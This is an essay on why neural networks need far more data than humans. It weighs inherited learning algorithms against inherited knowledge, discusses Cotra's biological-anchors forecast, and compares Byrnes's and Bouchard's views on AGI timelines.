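The formula also describes networks trained in the usual way. Gwern proposes training a network with trillions of weights on a small, varied and carefully filtered dataset, with very high learning rates. Such a network would perform badly for most of its training and memorise little, but might end up with solutions that generalise as well as people's. Nobody has shown that this works. If it does, Patel would be right about the different curve, but the missing ingredient would be a way of training very large networks.

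### Could known methods do the rest?

Knoche thinks most of the gap disappears once we stop comparing untrained networks with experienced adults, or models that only read with children who can see and touch. He says that explaining the rest by evolution "just relocates the question", because we still have to explain what evolution put in the genome and what it does there. His own answer includes priors, brain size and several methods that researchers already know.

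The most important of these methods is to learn a model of the world and practise inside it. Dreamer 4, a program from 2025, learned to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the actual game during training. An earlier approach used 100 times as much data and did worse. After about two hours of play in each of 26 Atari games, EfficientZero V2 beat the human benchmark in 15. It failed badly in some of the others, including Private Eye, which rewards the player only rarely. It scored 100 points there, compared with a human benchmark of about 70,000.

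Byrnes argues that imagined practice should count in a comparison with people. AlphaZero played about 40 million games of chess or Go against itself, and he would still care about that number if all but 100 of the games had been imagined. When people rehearse something in their heads, they mostly stop attending to the world, so rehearsal replaces real experience. A person who spent half of every day rehearsing at normal speed would gain only one imagined hour for each real one. Rehearsal could make up a thousandfold difference only if brains did it far faster than real time, perhaps unconsciously, which Byrnes finds implausible.

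His objection matters more for explaining how people learn than for engineering. An engineer with little real data and plenty of computing power can use imagined practice even if brains do something else.

Knoche points out that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text. In another method, a model learns to write new documents related to those it has, then trains on them too. This recovered up to about 60 percent of the improvement in question answering that 20 times more original text would have brought. Many such methods save data by using more computation, so Knoche expects human-like data efficiency to take a lot of computation.

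He accepts that AI still needs a few new algorithmic ideas, especially for building general world models and continuing to learn after training. He and Patel therefore disagree more about how unfamiliar the missing ideas will be than about whether any are missing.

### Knowledge or a better learner

Evolution could have given children knowledge about the world. It could also have made them better learners by giving them a learning rule, architecture, timetable or set of rewards that gets more out of experience.

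If evolution gave children content, a network with the same content might learn as fast as a child, and the gap would not be evidence that children have a better algorithm. But the genome can hold very little content compared with a leading model's weights. A better learning algorithm would fit easily, since it may need only a few kilobytes. If evolution supplied one, networks are still missing an ingredient, even if we call evolution pretraining. That ingredient would have a short description, and more training data might not supply it.

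This is a serious problem for anyone who uses evolution to dismiss the gap. The dismissal requires that we inherit content, but the size of the genome makes it more likely that we inherit a learner, though we may inherit some of both. The rewards that Marblestone emphasises are part of the learner, since they direct learning without containing the skill. Engineers can rediscover some of them. Agent57, a program with built-in rewards for novelty, beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a well-known Atari test, including games in which points are rare. Knoche expects simple drives such as curiosity to be easy to copy, but thinks that drives more closely tuned to human life may take a lot of computation to recreate.

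#### Compact priors

We could avoid the difficulty by supposing that the content is small but unusually useful, like the expectation that solid objects persist. This is possible, and it could explain much of a newborn's advantage over a random network.

A compact prior is a poorer explanation for an advantage over a pretrained model, which has already been trained on countless descriptions of objects and people. If text cannot teach such a prior, then AI lacks a built-in structure, and the gap still points to a missing ingredient. Experiments with built-in priors have also been discouraging so far. The priors greatly reduced the data needed to learn artificial languages that matched them, but reduced the data needed for real text by less than half.

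#### Priors bought with data

Another possibility is that networks can get from reading the same help that children inherit. This pretraining takes trillions of tokens, but developers need to do it only once. The models that learned the programming language Cangjie from its manual show how much pretraining can help with a new task.

A network can acquire priors from data only where there is enough of it, so an efficient learner would be valuable where data are hard to collect. *Headroom for AI development*, which puts the learning-efficiency gap at about an order of magnitude for models like GPT-4, lists several such cases, including robot demonstrations, adapting a model to one person, and translating a language the model wasn't trained on.

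The same problem arises when AI goes beyond what people can do, because no human examples exist at that level. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that AI can then produce its own data through reinforcement learning and by thinking for longer. Doing so would slow progress, but progress would still accelerate. If three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each now takes 50 percent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each still takes half as long as the one before.

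Current AI may therefore lack an ingredient that brains have, but it may not need that ingredient for most commercially useful work, because developers can make models very capable even if they learn inefficiently.

### Short to describe, hard to find

A learner that fits in a genome must have a fairly short description, but it may still be very hard to discover. In 2025, Byrnes illustrated this with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians had not proved it despite a million-dollar prize, but a proof could still be simple, since many proofs look elegant once someone has found them.

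The number of possible recipes explains part of the difficulty. A one-kilobyte recipe is one of 2<sup>8,000</sup> possible strings of bits, far too many to try. Researchers can narrow the search by building on partial successes, as evolution did. But this helps only if a partly correct learner already works better than its rivals, and one based on a half-understood theory of the cortex may not.

Testing a learning algorithm is also slow. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but the only way to find out whether a learning algorithm produces a capable adult may be to train it for the equivalent of many years. An AI system searching for better learning algorithms would therefore get much slower feedback than one searching for proofs.

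A short recipe may also take a lot of computation to run. Knoche thinks the code for training an artificial general intelligence (AGI) might fit in a few hundred lines, but that training would take at least a thousand times more computation than the best consumer graphics card could reasonably supply. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming card would be enough for both training and use. One commenter objected that storing each of the brain's 100 trillion connections in one byte would take 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a 32 GB card. For Byrnes to be right, most of those connections must do much less than a weight in a neural network does, or a computer must be able to replace them with something far more compact.

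### What counting evolution does to a forecast

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to estimate when AI would transform the economy (TAI stands for transformative AI). As Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains, she took the brain as proof that a certain amount of computation can produce general intelligence, and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. Her answer depends greatly on whether evolution counts as part of that training.

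| Starting point | What it includes | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime | 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or about 32 years | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| The genome | A model with one adjustable number per byte of the genome, which learns from trials that last years | about 10<sup>33</sup> |
| Evolution | 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second in all animals together, for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds | 10<sup>41</sup> |

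The genome figure is based on one trial of about five years for each of 750 million adjustable numbers, and a model that performs 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. The evolution figure comes mostly from tiny animals. Cotra assumed that about 10<sup>21</sup> creatures were alive at any time, each with roughly the computing power of a nematode worm.

Counting evolution as training multiplies the estimate by 10<sup>17</sup>. The lifetime figure is roughly the computation needed to run the human learner once, and the evolution figure is the computation animals did while natural selection was finding that learner. A short recipe would be of little use to engineers if they had to repeat that search to find it, but if they found it some other way, they would need only enough computation to run it.

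Cotra was sceptical of all three as guides. She multiplied the lifetime figure by about 1,000, partly because babies may be born with priors about faces, objects and language, which engineers would have to find by trial and error or a model would have to learn. Even then she thought the result was probably too low, since companies could already have afforded that much computation. She doubted the genome figure for a similar reason. If the size of the genome determined how hard it is to train a fast learner, a network that could pick up new video games as quickly as a person might have cost only about $2 million in 2020, but nobody had built one. The evolution figure assumes that human designers can do hardly any better than natural selection starting from a few dozen randomly connected cells.

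Some people have nevertheless treated the evolution figure as an upper limit. A forum post, *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's report*, points out that the figure omits the computation needed to simulate the environment those animals lived in. Reproducing evolution on a computer could therefore take more than 10<sup>41</sup> operations.

The forecast as a whole, with central dates in the 2050s, was much too slow. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander finds that Cotra was close on spending and on the falling price of computation. Her large mistake was to assume that better algorithms would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, when the actual improvement was about 200 percent. With growth in computing power included, the effective computation available to developers grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead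 of the expected 3.6.

Growth of 3.6 times a year covers a factor of 10<sup>17</sup> in about 31 years, and growth of 10.7 times a year covers it in less than 17. So even someone who counts all of evolution as training should expect a much shorter delay than Cotra's growth rates implied, if the faster growth continues. But the improvement was in computation, and a method that trains a model with fewer operations may still need as many words.

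Training GPT-3 took about 10<sup>23</sup> operations in 2020, and Alexander reports that real computation has since grown 3.6 times a year. At that rate, the largest training runs passed Cotra's lifetime estimate for the brain, 10<sup>24</sup>, within two years. The resulting models were very capable but still needed far more data than people do. If Cotra's estimate is roughly right, a shortage of computation doesn't explain this difference. Her estimate could be wrong by a large factor, though, so the comparison only moderately supports a missing ingredient.

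### Why Byrnes fears a jump and Bouchard expects a wait

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, agrees with Byrnes that scaling up language models will not produce AGI. Bouchard lists six unsolved problems: planning at several levels of detail, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Bouchard thinks researchers are very unlikely to solve all six within five to ten years, and that beyond that nobody can say whether AGI is 30 or 120 years away.

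Byrnes has said AGI will probably take 5 to 25 years, which overlaps with Bouchard's range, but the two disagree sharply about what happens next. Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, Byrnes expects it to reach superintelligence within about two years, and perhaps immediately. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He estimates that the remaining research will take 0 to 30 person-years.

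This also assumes that AI lacks one fairly simple thing, which he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that this core needs little compute to run. If so, discovering it would improve planning, learning and generalisation together, and thousands of groups would already own enough hardware to use it. Bouchard, by contrast, treats the problems as separate pieces of basic science.

If each of the six problems has an even chance of being solved within ten years, and the solutions are independent, the chance of solving all six in that time is 1 in 64. If a single discovery would solve them all, the chance is 1 in 2. Someone who expects one discovery also expects all six problems to be solved at once, which is why the change would look sudden.

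Byrnes's evidence for a single core is that one brain design, little changed since the split from chimpanzees, handles all six problems and let humans go on to invent farming, science and computers. This is a good reason to think the solutions are connected, but it does not show that they are one simple thing, because a brain also has many specialised parts and inherited drives. A commenter on *Foom and doom 1* accepted the simple core for the sake of argument but still doubted that the remaining work would be quick. Early versions of a new learner might contain only part of the idea and improve gradually, as neural networks did.

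The long wait needs more support too. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Alexander argues that the need for a breakthrough does not by itself put AGI far away. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The chance that the next breakthrough takes more than *x* further years, when the last one was *t* years ago, is then

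$$\frac{t}{t+x}$$

The transformer appeared nine years earlier, so there is an even chance of something equally important within nine more years and a 25 percent chance within three. Bouchard has argued that a trend means nothing without a theory of its cause, and so would reject this method. But if the timing of basic science is as unpredictable as Bouchard believes, it is hard to be confident that ten years is too short for another such advance.

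Bouchard's description of the starting point is also out of date. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* reported that language models had made no progress on any of the six problems, but scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 have since risen sharply, which is at least some progress on generalisation. The progress came gradually, over several models, and from the kind of AI that both writers expected to fall short. Byrnes's premise would have stronger support if a single change to how a network learns greatly reduced the data it needed for language, driving and unfamiliar games alike.
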